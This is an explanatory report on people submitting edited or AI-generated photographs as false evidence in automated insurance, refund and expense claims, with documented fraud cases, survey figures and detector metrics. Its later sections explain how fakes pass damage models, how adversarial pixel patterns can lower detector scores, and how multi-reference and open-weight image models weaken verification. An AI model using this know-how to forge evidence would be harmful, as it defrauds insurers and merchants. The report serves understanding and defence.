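# Edited and AI-generated images as false evidence in automated claims decisions

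## How photographs came to decide claims

People can use edited and AI-generated images as false evidence in requests for money that rely on a photograph, such as an insurance claim for a dented car, a refund request for a broken mug or an employee's expense claim for a lunch. Each request leads to a claims decision, which is to pay, refuse or investigate.

Motor insurers used to settle claims through adjusters, who assess losses on the insurer's behalf, working with repair technicians, according to *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024), an early trial of an AI model on insurance tasks. Many insurers now work from photographs that customers take. Other businesses have made the same change. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites banks that accept photographs of cheques and employers that repay expenses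 from photographs of receipts. Software reads many of these pictures, and some claims are paid without any person examining them, an arrangement known as straight-through payment.

### One car claim, step by step

A driver who scrapes a rear door against a post can start a claim by uploading photographs of the damage. Travelers, a large American insurer, introduced an AI assistant in February 2026 that guides customers through reporting a claim, then sends them to an online service where they can upload photographs and start an appraisal.

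The photographs follow a routine, and *RealityBench* (2026), a set of simulated scenes for testing how well AI models document physical work, reproduces the repair shops' version. One shot shows a whole side of the car from about two car lengths away. Another shows the damage square-on from arm's length, with part of the next panel in frame. A legible close-up of the number plate and a shot of the car beside a board with its vehicle identification number tie the set to one vehicle. The damage close-up matters most to the payment but contains the least evidence of whose car it is.

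Software then checks whether the pictures are sharp and well lit, whether the whole car is in frame, and whether the plate is readable. If they fail, the driver takes them again. A false picture that meets these standards passes, because the software checks only whether the next program can use the file.

The next step is recognising the damage. Researchers commonly sort exterior damage into six classes (dent, scratch, crack, shattered glass, flat tyre and broken lamp). *CarDD* (2022), a public collection of car-damage photographs, took these classes from the statistics of the Chinese insurer Ping An. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, tested three models on them. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o classified the damage correctly in 82% of pictures, a conventional image network trained for the task in 84%, and GPT-4o with extra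 training on car damage in 88%. The test used only 300 pictures, all of damaged cars, so it did not measure how often such a model would report damage on an undamaged car.

Reflections on shiny paint can mislead software that assesses claim photographs. *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation* (2024), a study of software that labels car parts in these photographs, shows an example in which the model mistook a reflection on a door for a strip of moulding. In *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen-VL, a small open model. It named the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time, but when asked where the damage was, it marked reflections and missed long scratches entirely. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may do better.

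Their remedy was a separate model that outlines the damaged pixels, and they made it the first step in a seven-step pipeline. Fixed rules estimate a cost from the outlined area and the affected parts, and another rule looks up the policy. A language model then writes the claim letter, a damage report, an assessment of coverage and a plan of action. Outlining takes about a quarter of a second, and writing each document takes about two seconds. The pipeline is a research prototype, and none of its steps tests whether the photograph is genuine.

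General AI models were poor at estimating costs in 2024, when GPT-4V did badly at it in the insurance trial mentioned above. Commercial systems also use other data. CCC Intelligent Solutions, a Chicago company whose software many American motor insurers use, combines image models with repair data and each insurer's own rules. According to *AI Speeds Insurance Claims Estimates for Better Policyholder Experiences*, a promotional post by the chipmaker NVIDIA, this produces estimates in seconds instead of days. The Norwegian insurer Gjensidige has used image recognition since July 2025 to judge whether a shop can repair a part or must replace it, and to choose the workshop, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

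Coverage rules then determine the payment. If the door costs $900 to repair and the driver has agreed to bear the first $300 of any loss, the insurer owes $600. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, describes the same process for storm damage to buildings, in which the image model assesses the physical damage and separate calculations apply repair costs, deductibles and limits. Those calculations don't check the damage assessment, so a false dent affects the payment exactly as a real one would. Green (2026) reports in *A $1,200 claim took eight months* that claims systems can now estimate from damage photographs how hard the impact was and how likely an injury is, so a false dent can also affect more than the repair payment.

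Before paying, the insurer gives the claim a fraud score, which rises with warning signs such as a policy bought days earlier or a run of similar claims. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells policies and settles claims largely by chatbot, describes in its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) software that searches for links between signals too faint for people to notice. Ping An credits its own fraud detection with savings of 10.51 billion yuan in 2025. These scores mostly reflect the customer and the circumstances, so a forged picture from someone with a clean record may barely raise them.

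The claim is then either paid or referred to a human reviewer. Lemonade's claims bot refers any claim that exceeds its authority to settle or raises a concern.

### A broken mug and a lunch receipt

A refund takes fewer steps. The buyer of a mug opens the order, chooses "arrived damaged" and attaches a photograph. The shop's software can check that the order exists, that the parcel came recently and that the buyer has not asked for refunds too often, and an image model can check that the photograph shows a broken mug. Return postage may cost more than the mug, so the shop may refund the buyer without asking for the mug back, which is called a refund-only claim. Nobody at the shop handles the mug, so the photograph is the only evidence of the damage.

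When an employee claims expenses by photographing a lunch receipt, text recognition reads the restaurant, date and amount, and software compares them with the company's spending limits before approving the repayment. Insurers process invoices in much the same way. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how the German insurer handles simple, frequent claims. Software extracts the text of an uploaded invoice, checks fields such as the date and policy number against the policy, and sends uncertain cases to staff. A convincing fake picture of an invoice would contain everything the software reads from a real one.

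### How many claims go through without a person

Several insurers have published automation figures for 2025, but they do not all count the same thing. Lemonade says it automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish and that its bot takes the first report 96% of the time. Allianz gives 49.7% for pet insurance in Germany. Ping An's *Technology Enablement as a Core Engine of Service Innovation* gives 70% for personal injury claims, the fastest of which took 51 seconds, and reports that software settled nearly a million claims outside motor insurance from end to end.

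Travelers' chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts that more than half of all claims qualify for "straight-through processing" and that customers choose it about two-thirds of the time, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. Together, these figures imply that at least a third of claims go through this process at Travelers, which handled 1.5 million claims in 2025. The magazine does not define the term, however, so a person may still look at some of those files. Gjensidige handled more than 900,000 claims and processed a "significant proportion" automatically, with no percentage given.

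Photographs of damaged cars probably play a small part in the high figures. Lemonade says the claims it pays almost instantly are simple theft and standard pet claims, and its customers support claims with receipts, notes of purchase and a video of themselves explaining the loss. Allianz's pet claims rely on invoices. For car damage, the best evidence comes from CCC, whose AI products more than 125 insurers use. Coverager's *CCC Intelligent Solutions crosses $1 billion in revenue* quotes its chief executive as saying that each product is used on between a low single-digit and a low double-digit percentage of claims. Those percentages overstate straight-through payment, since an insurer can use an AI estimate and still have an adjuster approve it. Use is growing quickly, though. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's AI products brought in about 11% of revenue and were growing by about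 45% a year, CollisionWeek (2026) reported.

Some insurers automate every step of a claim except the final decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a customer in Adelaide who loses A$250 of food in a power cut. Seven AI programs plan the work, protect the data, check coverage, confirm the storm, look for fraud, calculate the payout and write an audit summary, all in under five minutes. A member of staff then decides whether to pay. The scheme covers claims under A$500 and has cut the wait from several days to a day or less. This review guards against wrongful refusals, but it is less clear how well it guards against false photographs, since the reviewer works from a summary that the same programs wrote.

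### Four kinds of false evidence

A picture can mislead a claims decision in four ways, and the broken mug shows them all.

A buyer can make a false claim with an unaltered photograph. The photograph can be of something else, such as a stranger's broken mug copied from a website, or a mug that broke last year. The buyer can also smash the mug that the shop delivered and photograph the pieces. In that case the object and the date are correct, but the buyer's account of how the mug broke is false.

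An edited image is a real photograph whose content someone has changed, by hand or with an image model, a program that makes or alters pictures on instruction. For example, a buyer photographs an intact mug and has the model add a crack. A change to only one part of the picture is a local edit. The rest of the scene remains authentic, so the photo still shows the buyer's own kitchen table and perhaps the parcel label. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that people without professional editing skills could now add realistic damage to a photo of an undamaged car, choosing its location and severity. Debevoise gives subtler examples, in which a model enlarges a real but minor dent or water stain to increase the claim.

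A generated image is one that an image model makes without starting from a photograph. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes criminals producing accident photographs and police reports for crashes that never happened.

Different kinds of false photograph need different defences. Software that looks for traces of editing or generation cannot detect a copied or staged photograph, because neither contains those traces. Comparing a picture with others already on file can expose a copy but not a newly generated scene. Requiring the customer to take the picture live in the insurer's own app blocks stored files of every kind but does not prevent staging.

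### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Security writers call all four kinds adversarial inputs, meaning inputs made to obtain a wrong decision. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, for tiny pixel changes aimed at one model. If *x* is a photograph, *f(x)* the model's answer and *δ* a change to the pixels, the attacker looks for a *δ* that changes no pixel by more than a small limit *ε* but makes *f(x + δ)* differ from *f(x)*. A common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256, which most people would not notice. The attacker can calculate *δ* from the model's internals if they are available, or find it by sending many slightly different pictures and observing the answers.

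In a car claim, a narrow attack could make the damage model detect a dent in a photograph where any person would see a smooth door, so a reviewer who opened the file would catch it at once. An ordinary edit shows the dent to the reviewer too, so fraudsters have little need for a narrow attack against a damage model. Narrow attacks become useful against a detector, which is software that scores an image for signs of editing or generation. A forger can add a faint pixel pattern to a finished fake so that it scores low.

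### How to measure a detector

A detector's score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold above which the software flags the picture. Suppose a detector examines 100 images, 10 of them false, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False images | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine images | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of false images that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

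Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of genuine images correctly passed, so 80% and 90% give 85%. Plain accuracy would be 89%, but that measure is misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

The base rate is the share of claims that rest on false images. It is 10% if each picture in the table belongs to a separate claim. Precision is the share of flagged images that are false, here 8 of 17, or 47%. So more than half of the people whose pictures this detector flags have done nothing wrong, even though its balanced accuracy is 85%.

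Changing the threshold trades precision against recall. At a higher threshold, the same detector might flag 5 of the false images and only 2 of the genuine ones, which raises precision to 71% and lowers recall to 50%. The car-part study found the same trade-off when it discarded the parts with the lowest confidence scores. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it falls as false claims become rarer, even if the detector itself doesn't change.

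## Documented cases and what the counts show

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, so anyone who relies on one needs a rough estimate of the share of claims that use false images. Published cases show how a false image gets a claim paid, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a forgery is reported only if someone catches it.

### Refunds for undamaged goods

On 17 November 2025 a customer bought eight live crabs from a seafood seller named Gao in Jiangsu province, eastern China. The next day the customer claimed that six had arrived dead and sent photographs and videos of them, as Li (2025) reported in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*. Gao decided the claim herself and refunded 195 yuan, about $27. She then noticed that the number of male and female crabs differed between the photographs and the videos, and she posted her doubts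 online. Police found that the buyer had faked the evidence with AI, detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the money, according to China Daily.

China Daily also describes a citrus shop in nearby Jiaxing whose owner filmed every parcel before dispatch, recording the colour and size of the fruit and the serial number on the packaging. Over three months, buyers sent him unboxing photographs of rotten, shrivelled or insect-ridden fruit. He blamed the delivery and agreed to refund the first few. His daughter then spotted what looked like the remains of a watermark in the corner of one picture, and she sent the suspect images to the sales platform with the packing videos. The platform rejected her complaint for lack of evidence, and its service centre told her it could not determine whether AI had made the pictures. The orders totalled less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a criminal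 fraud case. Nobody has established how the buyers made the pictures, so they remain suspected forgeries.

A buyer asked a toy seller in Guangxi for a refund on a 50-yuan plush toy and sent a photograph in which it looked worn and dirty. The seller ran the photograph through an AI detection tool, which found signs of manipulation. The platform still sided with the buyer, and the seller's appeal succeeded only after he told the story on social media.

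Proving a forgery can cost far more than the refund. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes a durian seller who compared a buyer's photograph of mouldy fruit with his own shipping footage and concluded that the fruit was not his. He twice drove a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city, searched the bins near the buyer's home and found the packaging but not the fruit. Police concluded that the buyer had fabricated the pictures. The seller had spent more than 5,000 yuan, roughly 25 times the sum in dispute.

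Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, typically ships a new item as soon as a customer sends a photograph of a defect. Digiday's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands battle a surge of AI-driven return fraud* describes a shopper who sent the company pictures of torn sheets. The chief executive, Scott Tannen, noticed that the rip did not look like frayed cotton and that one image still carried an AI watermark. Before replacing anything, staff asked the shopper to show the damage on a video call, and the shopper never answered. The company then reviewed recent requests and found a handful of other pictures that looked AI-made. Most of those claims had stalled when staff asked for more proof, but Tannen said "there's probably some that got through".

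Bogg Bag, which makes moulded plastic-foam tote bags, caught an edited photograph because it already had the original. A customer had sent a photograph of twisted straps, and staff explained how to fix them. The customer then complained of a rip and sent the same photograph with a tear added. Bogg sees such cases only a couple of times a month.

### Sixty durians

The most serious of these refund cases comes from Hengshan, a county in Hunan, China. A man named Tan ordered fruit more than a hundred times in four months, used AI editing software to make it look rotten in pictures, and asked for refunds without returning anything. He then resold the fruit cheaply. *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑*, a report by the state broadcaster (央视新闻 [CCTV News], 2026), lists 60 durians of about five kilograms each and five boxes of large cherries, worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300) in all.

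A platform went to the police in January 2026. *湖南一男子网购生鲜用AI技术恶意索赔、转卖牟利1.6万元* (衡阳晚报 [Hengyang Evening News], 2026) reports that officers traced Tan through network addresses and order data, arrested him on 26 January and found 75 phones at his home. Hengshan County People's Court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. Without his 2024 fraud conviction, he would have faced six to nine months, possibly suspended.

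Neither report specifies whether software or staff approved each refund. Tan may have kept getting approvals by spreading his claims across many accounts. Hengyang Evening News reports that he operated accounts in bulk, and if he spread a hundred-odd orders across 75 phones, each account would have made only one or two claims. A check on how often a customer asks for refunds would then have found nothing unusual. The refunds were not trivial, at about 250 yuan for each durian or box of cherries.

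Several platforms responded by marking all of Hengshan as high-risk, and a police officer told CCTV News that residents could not buy durians or cherries online. Song Jian, a Beijing district court judge whom the broadcaster interviewed about the case, argued that platforms should promptly send high-risk orders to human review rather than leave the decision to algorithms or pass all the risk to merchants.

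### A host's claim against a guest

The home-rental platform Airbnb also handles hosts' damage claims against guests. In August 2025 the press reported that a host had billed a guest using photographs that the guest believed AI had altered. A coffee table appeared to have different damage in each picture. Airbnb first sided with the host and told the guest that she owed $7,000, according to Vice's *Airbnb host accused of using AI to fake 16k in damage*. She appealed unsuccessfully, pointing out the inconsistencies and offering an eyewitness to the state of the flat.

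Airbnb reversed its decision five days after The Guardian began asking questions. It refunded the guest $670, then $1,140, and finally offered back the full $5,700 she had paid for the stay. Vice reports that the host originally demanded $16,000, while TechSpot's article is titled *Airbnb guest says host used AI-generated images in false $9,000 damages claim*. Airbnb told the host that it could not verify his images, which is not a finding that they were forged, and warned him that another such report would end his membership. It also began reviewing how it had handled the case. Neither Vice nor TechSpot identifies who or what made the first decision. The guest wrote that Airbnb had apparently accepted the images "despite investigations", which suggests that someone had looked at them.

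*Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image* (Walker, October 2026) reports on another host, who used an AI-made picture of a disgusting toilet.

### Pictures shown to inspectors and judges

Officials also rely on photographs, and a fire service in south-west China accepted an edited one in July 2026. Inspectors in Zunyi had found electric bikes blocking an emergency exit at a housing estate and told the property company to have them moved. The company supplied an "after" photograph, which the fire service published beside the "before" picture on 28 July. Readers noticed that the two were framed identically, that the lettering on a poster behind the bikes had become nonsense, and that an awning support ran through a tabletop. Qian (钱, 2026), in *火灾隐患“整改后”图片被指为AI，遵义消防致歉*, quotes a member of the fire service's media staff, who thought the company had used AI to placate the local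 brigade and admitted that the service had not checked properly. Officers then supervised the removal of the bikes and took their own photograph.

No money was at stake in the Zunyi case, but an insurer that asks for proof of a completed repair relies on the same kind of picture. The case also shows that human review can fail, since staff had both photographs and published them together.

A landlord in Leeds, England, used an AI-generated image to claim that illegally sublet homes had smoke detectors. Council inspectors discovered the deception, and the landlord was convicted and fined, according to *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025) describes a cruder attempt, in which a plaintiff showed a judge photographs still marked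 "AI-generated" in the bottom right-hand corner.

### Insurance fraud in court

Two recent insurance convictions involved older methods. At Leeds Crown Court in March 2025, a man named Higgins pleaded guilty to fraud over a supposed hire-car crash in the United States. He had told his insurer that he swerved to avoid an animal, and the insurer paid him £59,987. Investigators then found that he was in the United Kingdom at the time and that the hire company did not exist. The court gave him a suspended two-year sentence and ordered him to repay the money. He had blamed deepfakes, as Insurance Business reported in *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer*.

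An Idaho jury convicted a man in April 2026 over an insurance claim for damage to a 2000 Chevrolet pickup, according to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Boise Man Convicted for Filing Fraudulent Insurance Claim* (2026). The damage was real, but investigators matched two claims and found that another insurer had already paid him for it. The department said the court in Ada County suspended a five-year prison sentence and imposed probation, 90 days in jail and community service.

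Of the fraud prosecutions described so far, only the Hunan case is known to have depended on AI-edited photographs. Insurers report a growing number of such pictures, as described below, but an insurer that spots one can simply refuse the claim, and few refusals reach a court.

Publicly reported cases also overrepresent careless forgeries and victims who persist. Several of the pictures still carried a watermark or showed something obviously impossible. Gao, the toy seller and the Airbnb guest all got their money back after complaining publicly or to the press. A competent forgery sent to a busy seller would not appear in the news.

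### What merchants and platform staff describe

*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens in ordinary disputes. The researchers interviewed 29 people, of whom 17 had handled refunds for merchants and 13 had worked for platforms; one person had done both. The merchants sold food, cosmetics, clothing and general goods, mostly through Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin, three of China's largest shopping platforms. In interviews averaging 48 minutes, the researchers asked participants to describe specific disputes, how they had judged the evidence and what happened next.

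They sorted the frauds into four phases of a sale:

| Phase | What fraudsters do | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | Register many accounts, exploit coupons and shipping subsidies, refund most of a discounted bundle | Invents plausible customer histories |
| Dispute | Send evidence of defects that do not exist | Adds mould, cracks or breaks to photographs and forges chat records |
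| Return | Get the refund first, then send back a counterfeit or have the courier reroute the parcel | Supplies pictures that trigger the early refund |
| Communication | Threaten bad reviews or official complaints, or demand a second payment outside the platform | Little of its own, though faked pictures add force to a threat |

False images matter most in the dispute phase. Participants described images edited to add mould to durians, add cracks to the edges of shoes, or turn red goods pink so that the buyer could complain of receiving the wrong item. One merchant found that someone had used a single manipulated photograph to claim from four shops at once. Some buyers didn't use software, but ripped a hole in a garment or broke a mirror and photographed the real damage.

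Several participants said that when a customer must return the goods, platforms often pay the claim before the parcel arrives, so the merchant cannot inspect the goods in time to challenge a false photograph. By the time the merchant opens the parcel and finds a counterfeit, the platform has closed the case, and one merchant said that it is then very hard to get the money back.

Software makes many of these decisions. One platform worker said a claim can go through the automated chain and get "refunded with just two pictures". Another said refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (under $3) are "basically directly approved" and written off as an internal loss. A merchant said an account in normal standing has its first few refund requests approved directly. These are individual descriptions, and a third platform worker thought refund-only claims should generally not be handled automatically, so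 the rules evidently vary.

Human review often starts because a customer is dissatisfied, rather than because a claim looks suspicious. One worker said the software makes offers first, and a person takes over only if the customer rejects them all. A forged claim that the software grants in full therefore never reaches a reviewer, although an honest customer's objection to a partial refund does. One reviewer said staff approve a claim by default when they cannot pick out a problem. Another said there is no time to analyse individual cases, and a third said nobody is rewarded for stopping a fraud.

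Merchants who suspect a forgery then have to prove it. Sellers of fresh food often have no record of the condition in which goods arrived, and fruit can spoil on the way. The platforms' tools may not help. One merchant said his platform's tools mainly check for watermarks, which a forger can remove. Twelve of the 17 merchants said gathering evidence took them far more effort than requesting a refund takes a buyer. One fruit seller makes about one yuan of profit per order, so contesting a single false claim costs more than it could recover. Eleven of the 17 also described work to protect their ratings, and some pay off buyers they distrust because a bad review would cost more than the refund.

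Merchants test claims by asking for more angles or a video, or by offering an exchange instead of money. People with faked pictures tend to refuse, and one platform worker said they usually cannot produce the extra material. But another participant said that most customers decline to provide real-time unboxing videos, and an honest buyer who has already thrown away a mouldy durian cannot film it.

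Zhang and colleagues also reviewed the policies of 14 large platforms, including Amazon, Temu, eBay and Walmart, and found that all of them allow some refunds without a return. Similar weaknesses may exist outside China, though the interviews cannot show this. The researchers state that they cannot establish from their sample how common AI refund fraud is and that participants may misremember. They also did not test any of the disputed pictures, so merchants could have missed good forgeries or mistaken honest customers for fraudsters.

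### Fraud that insurers detected

Insurers' own counts are larger and more precise, but they don't measure the use of edited or AI-generated images specifically. Aviva, a British insurer, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, an average of about £12,700 each, across every kind of claims fraud. Seven in ten of the cases it detected outside its newly acquired Direct Line brands were motor claims, and the company describes a shift from staged collisions to inflated costs for repairs, hire cars and injuries. Its main example is a deliberate crash that led to £470,000 in claims, which collapsed because video showed that none of the court witnesses had been there.

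Aviva reports a "growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but does not give the number. Its record fraud total does not establish growth either. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) points out that comparison with earlier years is unreliable because the total includes Direct Line's brands for the first time, after Aviva bought the company in July 2025. Aviva also credits its investment in data and investigators with catching more fraud, so part of any rise would reflect better detection.

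In November 2026 the Lithuanian insurer Lietuvos draudimas warned that AI forgeries in claims were increasing, according to the news agency ELTA's *Draudikai* (2026). Some customers enlarge real damage in a photograph, and others create pictures of damage that never happened. The head of the insurer's legal representation group said that vehicle claims used to dominate attempts at deception. This is evidence that the problem extends beyond the largest markets, but it is still one insurer's impression of the cases it caught. In September an investigator at the British firm Woodgate & Clark raised the opposite worry, that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). If that happens often, some of the claims that insurers count as AI fraud are honest.

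### What people say in surveys

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) reports opinions and intentions from surveys of 1,000 American consumers and 300 American claims professionals at manager level or above, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Verisk, which commissioned the surveys, sells fraud-detection tools to insurers.

Among consumers, 36% rated themselves at least somewhat likely to strengthen a claim with a minor edit that the insurer's rules forbid. The share was 55% for Generation Z and 12% for baby boomers. The 36% is not the share willing to commit fraud, because many consumers regard some edits as harmless. About half (52%) found it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast so that damage is easier to see. Far fewer accepted exaggerating damage (15%) or creating a photograph of damage that never occurred (13%), and people who accept an edit may never make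 one.

The professionals' answers don't measure how common fraud is. Ninety-nine percent said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation, but one doctored invoice in a career would be enough for someone to answer yes, and the question covers alterations made without AI. Sixty-six percent believed that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often, but nobody can know that from the claims they caught. In the same survey, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs, compared with 32% for deepfakes.

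Consumers had even less information on which to base an estimate. When asked how often people use AI to manipulate documents for insurance claims, 29% chose "very often", which the questionnaire defined as more than half of the time. That is probably an overestimate, since an insurer could hardly stay in business with so much fraud.

### Estimates from companies that sell defences

Estimates of retail return fraud come mostly from trade bodies and suppliers, and they disagree. Digiday, citing the National Retail Federation, an American trade association, and the returns company Happy Returns, reports that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent, at a cost of more than $100 billion a year. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites the same two bodies but puts the share at 9% of $849.9 billion in returns in 2025, or about $76 billion. A difference of year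 or definition may explain the gap. Both figures include older tricks such as returning worn clothes, and neither counts false photographs separately. Fraud specialists told Digiday that AI-generated images are still not the most popular technique, and that scammers also alter return labels so that an empty box appears to have reached the warehouse.

Insurance has similar numbers. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, states in *AI can create fake rental damage* that one in seven claims is "proven to be fraudulent" and attributes the figure to Adyen, a payments company. SAS does not explain which claims Adyen counted. The same passage puts the average fake claim at £84,000, more than six times the average in Aviva's total.

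Reports of rapid growth are hard to interpret without a total to compare them with. The chief executive of Yofi, a fraud-prevention company that works with thousands of brands, told Digiday that AI-made return claims had gone from one or two at a time to daily. One case a day across thousands of brands would still be very rare for any one brand, which is consistent with the couple of cases a month at Bogg.

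### Why the number of successful forgeries is unknown

None of these figures measures how many false images led to paid claims. The number caught depends on how many were submitted and what share the checks stopped. Suppose an insurer catches 200 false images in a year. If its checks stop 80% of all false images, 250 were submitted and it paid claims on 50. If its checks stop 20%, 1,000 were submitted and it paid claims on 800.

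Detected cases can rise even as fewer forgeries succeed. If 1,000 people submit false images each year and an insurer raises its detection rate from 20% to 40%, detected cases double from 200 to 400, while successful forgeries fall from 800 to 600. Readers of a headline about the doubling would think the problem was getting worse.

Press databases cannot show how often this fraud happens, because a tally of their entries would measure how much journalists write about it. For example, the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* names Vinted, Amazon and the French retailer Fnac as targets, but it is a machine-written summary of news coverage.

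An insurer could estimate the rate of successful forgery directly by auditing a random sample of paid claims. If investigators examined the cars behind 1,000 of those claims and found five in which the damage had never existed, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. For an insurer that pays a million such claims a year, that would mean roughly 2,000 to 12,000 successful forgeries. The range is wide, but the estimate would include forgeries that every other check had missed.

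The audit has to happen quickly, because after a repair it is hard to tell whether there was ever a dent. It would also miss staged damage, because the investigator would see real damage. Refund-only claims are even harder to audit, because by the time anyone asks to see a durian reported as mouldy, the customer will have thrown it away or, if the claim was false, eaten or sold it.

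## How false images are made and why deciding software accepts them

Several of the forgeries described above failed because of visible faults, such as a leftover watermark or nonsense lettering on a poster. Image models now produce fewer such faults. Much of the software that decides claims would not have detected these faults anyway, because its developers built it for other tasks.

### Generating a picture

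Most current image generators rely on diffusion, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, explain in a review of models available on 1 October 2026. Training starts with real pictures. A program adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, until nothing recognisable remains. If *x₀* is the original picture and *ε* the noise, the picture after *t* steps is

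*xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε*

where *aₜ* shrinks towards 0 and *bₜ* grows towards 1 as *t* increases. A neural network receives *xₜ* and has to estimate *ε*. After practising on millions of pictures, it can run the process backwards: it starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats until a clean picture remains. A second network turns the user's words into numbers that steer each step. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computing, and expand it at the end.

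An image generator has learned what photographs of dented doors have in common, so the highlights in a generated image usually bend around the dent as they would on real paint, even though the door doesn't exist.

### Changing one part of a real photograph

In masked editing, also called inpainting, the user marks a region and the model regenerates only that region, using the surrounding pixels to match the light and colour. Software can also choose the region. To build a test collection of 12,704 altered pictures, *DinoLizer* (2025) used an object detector to find and mask an object in each photograph, then had one of several models remove the object or replace it with something similar.

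In instruction-based editing, the user uploads a photograph and describes the change in words, without supplying a mask. The model then produces a new version of the photograph.

*TGIF2*, by Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of edited image that can look identical. Some tools paste the new region into the original photograph and leave the other pixels unchanged. Others regenerate the whole picture, so every pixel is new even where the scene seems unchanged. Methods that locate pasted regions struggle with fully regenerated pictures.

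Starting from a real picture also makes a fake more convincing. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google produced X-rays showing disease, some from a text description and others from a healthy person's X-ray. Radiologists recognised 45% of the synthetic images overall and did worse on those made from a real X-ray. A claimant who edits a photograph of their own car has the same advantage, and the edited picture still shows the real number plate.

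### What the image models of 2026 can do

The first advance was readable text in generated images. In 2025 The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed a convincing receipt, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, from a bar that does not exist. Wu and colleagues list several newer models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, whose makers advertise multilingual text and whole document layouts. The accuracy of the text still varies with the script, type size and layout.

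Models can also keep an object looking the same across several pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts ten. This weakens the common test of asking refund claimants for more angles, because a forger may now be able to supply them. Wu and colleagues conclude that pictures made from the same references do little to corroborate each other. The same reasoning applies to the views that a repair shop or insurer requests of a damaged car.

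Faults in false images have become easier to fix. With conversational editing, a user can ask the model to correct one detail, such as a rip with the wrong kind of edge, and leave the rest unchanged. Some models also search the web for reference material, so a false storm picture can include the correct street sign, and checking the sign does not show whether the storm happened.

Low prices let a forger make many versions of an image and submit the best one. Google and ByteDance both sell fast, cheap versions of their models for bulk use, and Zhang and colleagues call the cost of fabricating a defect negligible. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The company then receives no requests that it could refuse, and users don't need an account that it could suspend. Qwen-Image 2.1, which can edit a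 marked region of an image, is available in this form.

Many of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the models, but outside evidence is consistent with them. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a paper that introduces a detector, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produces more coherent scenes, cleaner textures and fewer small flaws than earlier generators.

Forgery remains harder when the original has a strict format. Vinogradov (2026) tested publicly available models in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* and found that their identity documents looked right on the surface but did not reproduce the structural and forensic details of real ones. Dents and broken mugs are easier to fake because examiners have no template to compare them with, as they do for passports.

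### The question that a damage model does not answer

A damage model learns from photographs in which people have outlined and named the damage. Outlining is slow, so for *CrashCar101*, Parslov, Riise and Papadopoulos (2023) generated their training images instead. Their program added dents, scratches, cracks, shattered glass and broken lamps to three-dimensional models of cars, then rendered 101,050 images with every damaged pixel already labelled.

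The damage in the rendered images never happened, but its labels, such as "dent", were correct. When models were given only one labelled real example of each damage type, those first trained on the rendered cars scored 6.3 to 17.9 points higher at outlining real damage than those first trained on general photo collections. The score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. Artificial damage therefore seems to share many of the features that a model uses to identify real damage.

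When such a model examines a close-up of a door, it might return 0.93 for "dent", 0.04 for "scratch" and small values for the other types. No output means "this dent is false". An insurer needs to know whether the damage is real, and that probability has two parts:

*P(real dent) = P(visible dent) × P(genuine, given a visible dent)*

The damage model estimates only the first part. A system that pays claims based on its output alone treats the second part as equal to 1. If the picture shows a convincing false dent, a model that outputs "dent" is correct by the standard its developers set.

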